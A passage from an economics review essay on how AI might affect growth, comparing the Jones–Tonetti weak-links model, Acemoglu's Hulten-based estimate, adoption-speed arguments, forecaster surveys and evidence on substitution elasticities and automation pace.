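| If people keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

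If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth stayed at 2% a year. The paths to the three endings are almost identical for 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures of 2080 whether the economy was heading for an explosion or stagnation.

Leaving even 3% of tasks to people makes a large difference to growth because of the Baumol effect. Those tasks eventually account for almost all income, and output can then grow only as fast as people improve at them. Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. However, the 3% is an illustration, and they give no evidence that people will keep doing any task forever.

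When the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback from output to research and back. Jones and Tonetti call this Φ. If output rises by 1%, the extra research, automation and investment eventually raise it by a further Φ%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as in the condition that Davidson and colleagues derived. If it is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

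g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the simulation based on past patterns, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year. That would be a tenfold rise in the growth rate, but the economy takes far more than a century to approach it. For the simulation based on computers, Φ is 2.06 and growth explodes.

The long-run figure of 19% is too sensitive to Φ to serve as a forecast. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and a value just above 1 would give an explosion. In January, when Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.40. Their estimate of the income gain by 2060 changed much less, from 19% in January to 13% in March. If automation continues as before, the model is a much better guide to the next few decades than to the distant future.

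Jones and Tonetti revised the paper again in May 2026. In his slides from that month, Jones shows an income gain on past patterns of about 15% by 2060, close to the March figure. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reports that growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% in 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March version, and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ doesn't automatically make the simulated economy slower, because Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the same history each time and other parameters change along with σ.

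The paper presents the two simulations as extremes, with the future likely to combine elements of both. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at twice its long-run rate, so it doesn't describe the actual economy. But AI could have a larger effect than this simulation shows. Computers improved quickly while people still did the hardest parts of designing and making them, and AI might take over those parts too.

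Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. After that, energy and other physical inputs would be the main weak links, and σ between human and automated tasks would hardly matter. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes when machines take over the last human tasks, so the disagreement is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor bases the early date mainly on AI's rapid progress at longer and longer computer tasks, and expects that progress to carry over to physical work. Success in software is only indirect evidence for such a big step.

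Jones himself expects large changes eventually. In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), he argues that growth could well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his slides, he says he believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

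### Directed research and digital workers

Dominic Coey's essay on why economists and AI optimists disagree contains the most detailed criticism of the model. Coey accepts the model as a reasonable way to measure the effect of past automation, but he doubts that it can predict the effect of AI. He published the essay in early March 2026, before Jones and Tonetti added the simulation based on computers. That simulation partly addresses his complaint that the model extrapolates from a period before modern AI, but not his objections to the model's structure.

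Coey's first criticism is that the model leaves out firms' ability to aim their research at the tasks that hold everything else back. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But firms' incentive to target a weak link would grow over time, because it takes a rising share of spending and anyone who automated it could earn a fortune. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, an issue of a newsletter about the economics of AI, reports a similar argument that workers in bottleneck tasks face the highest risk of automation.

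The best reply is that this incentive isn't new. For decades, hospitals, schools and builders have had strong reasons to save labour, and inventors have had strong reasons to help them. The historical pace of automation already reflects those efforts, so rising rewards alone are unlikely to speed it up much. AI would also have to make research on automating the hardest tasks more successful than it has been. It might, but the size of the reward isn't evidence that it will.

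Coey makes a more fundamental point about digital workers, which he suggests adding to the model as a third kind of input, besides people and ordinary machines. Firms could buy more digital workers whenever they wanted, so the slow growth of the human workforce would matter less. He argues that AI is already becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, machines completely replace people in any task they take over, and firms can already buy more of them, so a digital worker is mathematically just another machine. It changes the result only if it can do tasks that other machines can't, or if it improves faster than they do. For example, a million digital programmers would make software extremely cheap, but by the formula for unlimited software this would add only a few per cent to output. Digital workers that could learn almost any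 job would change the result, because they could take over the remaining human tasks in quick succession.

The model gives a rough estimate of that effect. At σ = 0.3, each percentage point of automation a year makes labour 1.43% more effective. At the historical pace of 1.7% a year, automation adds 2.4 percentage points to growth. If machines took over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year, it would add about 14 points, provided that machines improved fast enough to keep labour's share of income stable. A general digital worker could therefore produce a take-off even if weak links strongly constrain growth. Whether Coey is right depends on how many kinds of work such a worker can do, which can't be determined from the model.

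Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas alike, so it can't describe AI that improves itself. Davidson and colleagues do model self-improvement, but they assume a σ of 1 when deriving their low thresholds for an explosion, so they don't show that self-improvement would overcome strong bottlenecks.

AI might also make ideas easier to find. Coey suggests that it could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a per cent. If the increase were half a per cent, Φ based on past patterns would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. But if growth started at 2%, the explosion would be nearly 120 years away by Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for the waiting time, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth). Better research could also make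 initial growth faster, but crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a take-off within decades.

Finally, the model doesn't allow people and machines to work together on a task, so a better machine can replace a worker but can't make the worker better at the same job. Coey thinks this may understate growth, since many people use AI as a partner rather than a replacement. Defining tasks more narrowly solves part of this problem. When AI drafts a contract and a lawyer checks it, drafting and checking are separate tasks, and the lawyer can spend the time saved on checking more contracts. But if AI also helps the lawyer notice mistakes, the lawyer gets better at checking. People would then improve at their tasks by more than the assumed 0.5% a year. Even if they kept 3% of tasks forever, improving at those tasks by 2% a year would be enough to sustain today's growth rate.

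## The case for a modest and gradual effect

Jones and Tonetti ask what happens once machines do most tasks extremely well. Some economists doubt that AI will get that far in the next decade or two. They expect it to make a small share of work somewhat cheaper, in which case growth would rise only a little even if there were no weak links.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose that trucking accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then do everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources. Charles Hulten proved a general version of this result in 1978. For a small improvement in one activity,

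gain in TFP = cost share of the activity × saving on it

If trucking becomes slightly cheaper, people might ship more goods, but this adds almost nothing to the gain. In a competitive market, they were already buying trucking up to the point where a little more was worth only what it cost. The theorem therefore holds only for small improvements in competitive markets. If a monopoly keeps the price of trucking far above its cost, extra trucking is worth more than it costs to provide, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

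The formula stays fairly accurate even for large savings. If tasks that make up half of all costs become 50% cheaper, it gives a total saving of 25%. When workers can move freely between tasks, the exact figure is 25% if σ is 0, 27% if σ is 0.5 and 29% if σ is 1. The value of σ matters much more when tasks become almost free, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for unlimited cognitive work.

An estimate from this formula is therefore low because AI affects few tasks or saves little on each, not because of weak links.

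### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate AI's effect over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four factors:

- Tasks that AI could do, or greatly speed up, account for 19.9% of GDP. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the underlying ratings of what language models can do.
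- Using AI would be profitable in 23% of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would save money by automating only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do, at the costs of the time.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is the average from two experiments, in which an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% more productive and ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at writing.
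- Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of these tasks, and AI saves nothing on the rest.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

So AI affects 4.6% of the economy and cuts costs there by 15%, which raises TFP by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's headline figure is slightly lower, at no more than 0.66%. A labour share of 53% instead of 57% would account for the difference.

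Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work, like finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

### Which inputs make the difference

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much. They tripled the share of exposed tasks, to 60%. They roughly doubled the share that would be profitable, to 50%, and raised the labour saving by half, to 40%.

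The largest change is the least convincing because the 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities people need in their jobs rather than the tasks they do. A job can require abilities that AI has even if AI can't do most of the work, so 60% is probably too high for the formula.

But 19.9% looks too low, as Arnon (2025) explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. For convenience, they gave a score of 0.5 to the middle group, where AI could do 50% to 90% of each task. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and left the whole group out. Arnon, who works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counts these tasks at 70% and finds that 40% of labour income is exposed.

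Evidence on the other two inputs has also changed. Keeping the profitable share at 23% for a decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper to use. Aghion and Bunel cite a projection from the same computer vision study that the share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by roughly 22% a year, the rate at which computing had been getting cheaper.

The early experiments on labour savings used tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and the first versions of GitHub Copilot. For the more recent *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude examine 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, and Claude estimated that AI reduced the time needed by about 80%. If every firm adopted the models of 2025 within ten years, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour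 productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth.

An estimated time saving of 80% is probably too high for ordinary work. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the result after the conversation, and people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well. In a test on software tasks, Claude's time estimates tracked actual times almost as well as developers' own estimates did, but Claude's were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

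In January 2026 Anthropic roughly halved its productivity estimate to allow for failed tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports. When software called Claude directly, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take over five hours. In chats, where people could correct it, its success rate would fall to 50% only for tasks of around 19 hours. Anthropic adds up productivity gains on a logarithmic scale, so halving the estimate is like reducing the average time saving from 80% to about 55%.

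The table combines these newer inputs. Labour's share is 57% throughout.

| Calculation | Exposed tasks | Share profitable | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| The same, with Arnon's exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| All three inputs updated | 40% | 50% | 55% | 6.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

With updated inputs, AI adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, nine times as much as in the original calculation. Because firms would also invest more, annual labour productivity growth would rise by about one percentage point, producing a boom like the one from 1995 to 2004.

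The 40% is based on ratings from 2023, and AI can do more now. But the updated figure assumes that firms adopt AI within ten years wherever it is profitable. Arnon adds a gradual adoption path and keeps the initial profitable share at 23%. On that basis, AI raises TFP by only 1.5% by 2035, and its contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

Other estimates fall in the same range. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP a year, using a model that includes the links between industries. At the high end, Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 a gain of just under 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity a year for ten years after widespread adoption (cited in Cunningham, *Forecasts of AI growth*, 2025).

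A take-off that added 2 points a year to TFP growth would require AI to halve the labour cost of about 70% of all work. That share is much more than language models can do on their own, because it would have to include a lot of physical work, such as construction, nursing and transport.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures the gain from doing existing work more cheaply. A product that doesn't exist yet has a cost share of zero, so the formula assigns no value to inventing it. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of work and changes in quality among the effects missing from the projection.

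A more serious omission is the effect of new research on the rest of the economy. If a country spends 3% of its income on research and AI halves its cost, the formula gives a gain of 1.5%. But the country could instead do twice as much research for the same money, and the resulting ideas could raise productivity in every other activity. Aghion and Bunel therefore call their estimate a possible lower bound. They also see a risk that the gain could be smaller, because a few large firms already dominate the supply of data and computing power and could keep out new competitors.

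Acemoglu's formula can't describe full automation either. It takes the amounts of labour and capital as given, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument firms keep adding digital workers. The cost shares would also change completely as automation spread. Acemoglu's method is therefore a reasonable guide to the next ten years if AI remains a tool for certain tasks, but it provides no evidence that AI will remain one.

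### AI as a normal technology

A saving of 6.3% spread over 30 years instead of ten would add only 0.2 percentage points a year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the transition to take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, could transform the economy, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it widely. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms across the profession to adopt the tool is diffusion.

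A developer can release a better model every few months, but that does little to speed up the last stage. A law firm, for example, has to decide who checks the tool's work, who is liable for mistakes and how to charge for a job that no longer takes many hours. Courts and insurers may have to change their rules too.

Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Errors like this may appear only in actual use, so hospitals have good reason to introduce such tools gradually.

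The forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI is adopted. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) quotes an OECD report that puts the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year if AI spreads slowly. The gain could reach 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable.

The main reply is that AI may help with its own adoption. An AI agent can move a firm's records, train its staff and write programs to connect its old systems, whereas electricity couldn't redesign the factories that used it. Firms might need little reorganisation to use an agent that works with the same email, documents and software as a human employee. New firms could also build their business around AI and take customers from slower rivals.

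AI's ability to help with its own adoption is a good reason to expect faster adoption than in the past, but it speeds up some parts of the process much more than others. Many of the steps that hold adoption back are legal or social. Suppose a hospital would normally need ten years to adopt a system, with four for software and training and six for trials, approvals and new contracts. If AI made the first part five times faster and left the second unchanged, adoption would still take almost seven years.

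A slow start is also weak evidence of what comes later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for one-off gains supports the point, since steady automation can produce ordinary growth for decades before growth surges. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for the 2030s than for the second half of the century.

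### What economists and forecasters expect

In its 2025 survey *AI and Growth*, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panels of leading economists whether AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" to the US and Western Europe within ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, compared with 44%, 50% and 6% of the European panel.

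The question didn't define "substantial", so those who agreed weren't necessarily predicting a take-off. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. By that standard, the effect estimated in the updated version of Acemoglu's calculation would count as substantial.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast average annual US growth over five-year periods, first based on everything they believed about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by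 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47%, and slow progress 39%. The table shows the median forecasts for the five years before 2050.

| Group | GDP growth | GDP growth if AI progress is rapid | TFP growth | TFP growth if AI progress is rapid |
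|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Every group's median forecast of GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4% or 2.5%, close to the recent rate. In the rapid scenario, GDP growth somewhat understates productivity growth because economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI experts forecast much higher GDP growth than economists in that scenario but the same TFP growth, which would make sense if they expect investment in machines to contribute more.

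The median forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% chance that GDP growth around 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 often expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out.

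These forecasts are weak evidence for a modest effect. The economists mostly justified them by the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips, so the survey largely repeats existing arguments. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and only a small fraction took part, although reweighting the economists' responses to match the economists invited changed the results little. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter horizons.

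The slow scenario may also be out of date for software. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Anthropic's success rates suggest that AI was already close to this in late 2025, at least with a person guiding it.

However, faster AI progress alone would not persuade most economists to expect a take-off. Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect GDP to grow only one percentage point a year faster two decades later.

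## Can automation remove the weak links fast enough?

The effect of highly capable AI on growth would depend mainly on σ and on how fast machines take over tasks from people. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and estimate that the number of human tasks has fallen by 1.7% a year. Davidson and colleagues set σ at 1 when they derived their low thresholds for an explosion. Official statistics don't record the output of individual tasks, so economists have to infer σ from other evidence.

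### Estimates between capital and labour

Most of that evidence concerns capital and labour. When wages rise relative to the cost of equipment, firms use more equipment per worker, and σ between capital and labour measures how much more. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) estimated σ at around 0.5, using yearly changes in the inputs, output and costs of 61 American industries between 1987 and 2021.

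Such estimates always depend on an assumption about technology. Over those years, capital per unit of labour in the US private sector grew by 1.7% a year, and wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. The two figures are linked by

1.7% + b = σ × (0.9% + b)

where b is how much faster capital's productivity grows than labour's. If technology improved both equally, b is zero and σ is about 1.9. But the same data also fit a σ of 0.5, if capital's productivity fell by 2.5% a year relative to labour's. To choose between such combinations, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital and labour are unrelated to each other, and calls this assumption "heroic".

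Falling capital productivity sounds odd when machines keep getting better, but automation can produce it by spreading the existing machines over more tasks.

Other studies mostly find values below 1. Young cites a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues in which three quarters of 3,186 estimates, drawn from 121 studies, were below 1. According to Young, the review puts the typical value at about 0.5 after correcting for publication bias. Jones and Tonetti use the review's figure of 0.3, which is also corrected for weaknesses in the studies' methods.

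The most important exception is information technology and intellectual property, such as software. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* found that in nine European countries between 1996 and 2020, σ between this newer capital and labour was above 1, although it fell after 2008, while σ for traditional capital was below 1. AI belongs to the newer kind, so an average over all capital may understate how easily AI can replace workers.

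### From capital and labour to tasks

None of these studies observed tasks. When wages rise, firms can rely more on tasks that machines already do, and can also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of σ between capital and labour may include both responses, but σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks and choose a value towards the bottom of the range.

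This is a good reason to expect σ between tasks to be lower, but it doesn't favour 0.3 over 0.1 or 0.4. It also may not apply to Young's estimate. In Young's equations, automating a task changes the productivity of capital and labour, which Young estimates separately from σ. If the method separates them well, Young's estimate of 0.5 is already close to σ between tasks.

The distinction also explains how Jerbashian's result could be compatible with strong weak-link effects. Software can replace a bookkeeper almost completely, but more bookkeeping does little to make up for a shortage of electricians.

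Evidence on the materials and services that firms buy from one another is more mixed. In Young's best-fitting model, firms find it hard to replace these purchases with their own labour and equipment, but in the second-best model they find it easy. A study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, by Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, is clearer. In the months after the earthquake, the American subsidiaries of Japanese firms cut output roughly in line with the fall in their imports, which implies a σ close to zero. But firms can't redesign a product or find a new supplier in a few months, so the result is weak evidence about σ over decades.

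Jones and Tonetti's own accounts provide another check on σ. At the measured pace of automation, a σ of 0.3 implies that general improvement, which includes people getting better at their tasks, was −0.1% a year between 1950 and 2023. A σ of 0.5 implies −0.9% a year, which is hard to believe over 73 years. Either σ is no higher than about 0.3, or ChatGPT's estimates overstate the pace of automation. If automation was half as fast, a σ of 0.5 would fit the data without any decline, so the case for 0.3 depends on how accurate the estimated pace is.

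### Cheap computing and uneven progress

Jones and Tonetti also base their choice of σ on computing's share of US business income, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computers became far cheaper. This suggests a σ below 1.

However, the size of the fall suggests a σ well above 0.3. Suppose that computing became 10% cheaper each year between 2000 and 2023 relative to everything else, which would be slow for computers. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses, computing's share would have fallen to 0.8%. It actually fell to 3.0%, which implies a σ of about 0.85. A faster fall in price would put σ even closer to 1.

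σ could still be low if computers kept taking over new tasks, because that would have supported their share. The share rose in the late 1990s, so new uses evidently outweighed falling prices then. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether weak links are severe and automation is rapid, or weak links are mild and automation is slow.

Other indirect evidence comes from industries that depend on one another. An electric car needs a good battery as well as a good motor, so fast progress in motors is worth less if batteries lag behind. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) found that an industry innovates less and has slower TFP growth when progress among its suppliers is uneven. It estimates that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had been as even across industries as it was between 1977 and 1987.

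This supports the idea of weak links, but it measures how suppliers affect innovation and can't be converted into a value of σ. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, published with the paper, also disputes the paper's account of the US slowdown. It argues that the account doesn't explain the main postwar changes in US productivity growth, which slowed after the early 1970s, recovered in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The comment attributes this to the paper's main dataset.

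Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes a prediction by Acemoglu and colleagues, which they call "perhaps even rash", that aggregate productivity would take off rapidly once the lagging industries caught up. AI that mainly improves software would widen the gaps between industries. But if the prediction is right, using AI to improve construction or health care could raise aggregate productivity by more than those industries' own gains suggest.

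### Whether σ rises over time

People have more ways to avoid a shortage over 30 years than over one year, so long-run σ may be higher than these estimates. Firms can redesign the work. Grocers once employed clerks to fetch goods from behind a counter, and self-service shops removed most of that task without automating it. Buyers can also change what they want. Live music was a classic case of slow productivity growth, but recordings let one performance reach millions of people.

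Self-service shows that redesign often removes a human task. The task model treats this as faster automation, so treating it as a higher σ too would exaggerate its effect. Recorded music is a better example of a high σ, because listeners accept a different product in place of the scarce one.

One study of lasting wage differences casts doubt on the claim that σ rises a lot over time. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval compared American factories in areas with different wages. These differences usually last long enough for firms to adapt, so a large rise in σ should show up in the comparison. But they estimated that σ between capital and labour is 0.5 to 0.7, a little higher than Young's estimates and still well below 1.

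Rising spending on slow-growing activities would also count against the claim. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that food and televisions became much cheaper over several decades, while health care and education took a growing share of income. Buyers evidently didn't replace health care and education with the cheaper goods. But people also tend to spend a larger share of their income on health care as they get richer, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't explain the whole increase.

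The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that the long-run σ between broad groups of tasks is above 1, but it doesn't rule out 0.7. At that value, weak links would still limit output, but much less severely.

### How fast the human share must fall

Even a low σ doesn't prevent an explosion if tasks pass to machines quickly enough. Suppose that people do a fraction h of all tasks and AI does the rest. L is the amount of human labour, and C is the amount of AI labour, measured in workers' equivalents. If each kind of labour is spread evenly over its tasks, the task model gives

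spending on human tasks / spending on AI tasks = [h/(1 − h) × (C/L)^(1 − σ)]^(1/σ)

When σ is below 1, adding AI labour raises the share of costs that goes to human tasks (the Baumol effect), while automating more tasks lowers that share by reducing h.

Davidson and colleagues derive how fast automation must proceed for the two effects to balance. Bottlenecks don't stop an explosion if the human share of tasks falls at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI labour to human labour grows. AI's share of costs then doesn't shrink, and the feedback from AI to output and research doesn't weaken.

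Suppose σ is 0.3 and AI labour per human worker doubles every year. The human share must then shrink by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62, each year, which is a fall of 38%. The table gives the required annual fall in other cases.

| σ | AI labour per worker grows 10% a year | It doubles every year | It grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 38% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 29% | 68% |
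| 0.7 | 2.8% | 19% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 7% | 21% |

A doubling of AI labour every year isn't an extreme assumption. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has recently doubled about every ten months, and better software lets each chip do more work. During an explosion, AI labour also grows faster and faster, so automation has to speed up to keep pace.

At σ = 0.3, the share of essential tasks done by people would have to fall by 38% a year to keep up if AI labour doubled every year relative to human labour. Historically, the share has fallen by 1.7% a year, which would be enough only if AI labour grew by no more than about 2.4% a year relative to human labour. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of the essential tasks in 2023. With AI labour doubling every year, that share would have to fall to about 2% within five years and 0.2% within ten.

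Automation roughly kept pace with the slower improvement of earlier machines. Otherwise capital's share of US business income would have fallen, but it rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023.

A take-off requires much less automation than an explosion. At σ = 0.3, if the human share fell by 5% a year, automation would add about seven percentage points to annual growth, provided that machines improved fast enough to do the new tasks well. A 5% annual fall is three times the historical pace of automation and about an eighth of the pace needed to keep up with yearly doubling. Over the next few decades, the speed of automation matters more for growth than where σ falls within the range of most estimates, because tripling the pace triples automation's contribution, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it by 40%.

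### Whether automation could speed up that much

Jones and Tonetti found the fastest automation in computer manufacturing, at 4.2% a year, followed by software at 3.2%, carmaking at 2.4% and retail at 1.6%. If the whole economy matched computer manufacturing, automation would still be much too slow to keep up with AI labour that doubled every year, but it would be fast enough for a take-off.

These rates describe a period when engineers usually had to design a separate machine for each kind of task. Bayesian Investor argues that this began to change about a decade ago, when AI systems started to apply what they learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data would barely show such a change, because the industry series end between 2017 and 2023. If one system could learn most jobs, machines could take over many tasks within a few years of each other, without a separate invention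 for each.

Bayesian Investor also argues that robots' software can already learn about as well as people can, so the main obstacles are now training data, computing power and ordinary engineering. This makes a sharp break from the past more plausible, but firms would still have to build the robots and train them for each workplace.

Training data might limit the pace of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that people and machines produce while doing it. In this model, a low σ can speed up automation. Scarce tasks become expensive, so the economy devotes more resources to them, and this extra work produces the data that machines need to take them over.

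Even so, automation eventually becomes slow if the number of machines is fixed. The human share of tasks then falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, but not again until year 40. People keep the remaining tasks, even those machines could do, because human labor is still cheaper.

When firms can use output to build more machines, however, Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth explodes at a finite date, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The proof shows that slow automation may only delay an explosion, but it doesn't show that one would happen within decades. Data also spreads unevenly between tasks in the model, so data-rich industries could automate quickly while people still did most of the work elsewhere.

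### Tasks that machines never take over

Both sides accept that, with σ below 1, the acceleration must end if people keep some essential tasks forever. AI labour can keep growing, but the human share of tasks can't fall below the share that those essential tasks make up. The condition for an explosion therefore eventually fails, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

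Before that point, output could rise enormously. In the task model with σ at 0.3, output per worker rises about 14-fold as the human share of tasks falls from 19% to 3%, if AI's share of costs stays constant. At the historical pace of automation, that decline would take more than a century, and growth might never look unusual. If it took 40 years, output per worker would grow by almost 7% a year, which would be a take-off by any ordinary standard.

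## What could stay scarce: human work, energy, materials and permission

An input can hold growth back for good only if machines can't supply more of it and growth can't do without it. Its cost share then indicates how far output could rise before the limit became serious. Suppose that one input stays fixed while every other input becomes unlimited. By the formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to software, output rises by a factor of

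(1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the fixed input's cost share today.

| Cost share of the fixed input | Rise in output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7-fold | 100-fold | 46,000-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 1,100-fold |
| One third | 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 13-fold |

A scarce input with a small cost share usually leaves a lot of room for growth, but much less if σ is very low.

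### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Human work is the most obvious thing that could stay scarce, but Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that it won't limit growth forever. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays finite. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

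This definition of a bottleneck covers more than weak links. In the example with tasks A and B, output could grow without limit when σ was 2, even with B fixed. But the value of an extra unit of B would also grow without limit, so Restrepo would still count B as bottleneck work. The same holds for any constant, finite σ. Work can be supplementary only under a different kind of demand, where buyers give up a service once it becomes too expensive.

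Restrepo assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that computing power keeps growing without limit. AGI here means knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines.

Now suppose that machines do one bottleneck task and people do another. As computing power grows, machines do more and more of their task, so each addition to it is worth less. The human task becomes the scarce one. At some point, computing power is worth more in the human task, even if machines are very inefficient at it. If the two tasks are equally important, this happens when

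amount of machine task / amount of human task = c^σ

where c is how many times as much computing power the human task takes. If it takes 1,000 times as much, the threshold is about 32 when σ is 0.5 and about 8 when σ is 0.3. The more strongly a task holds back the rest of the economy, the sooner it pays to automate it.

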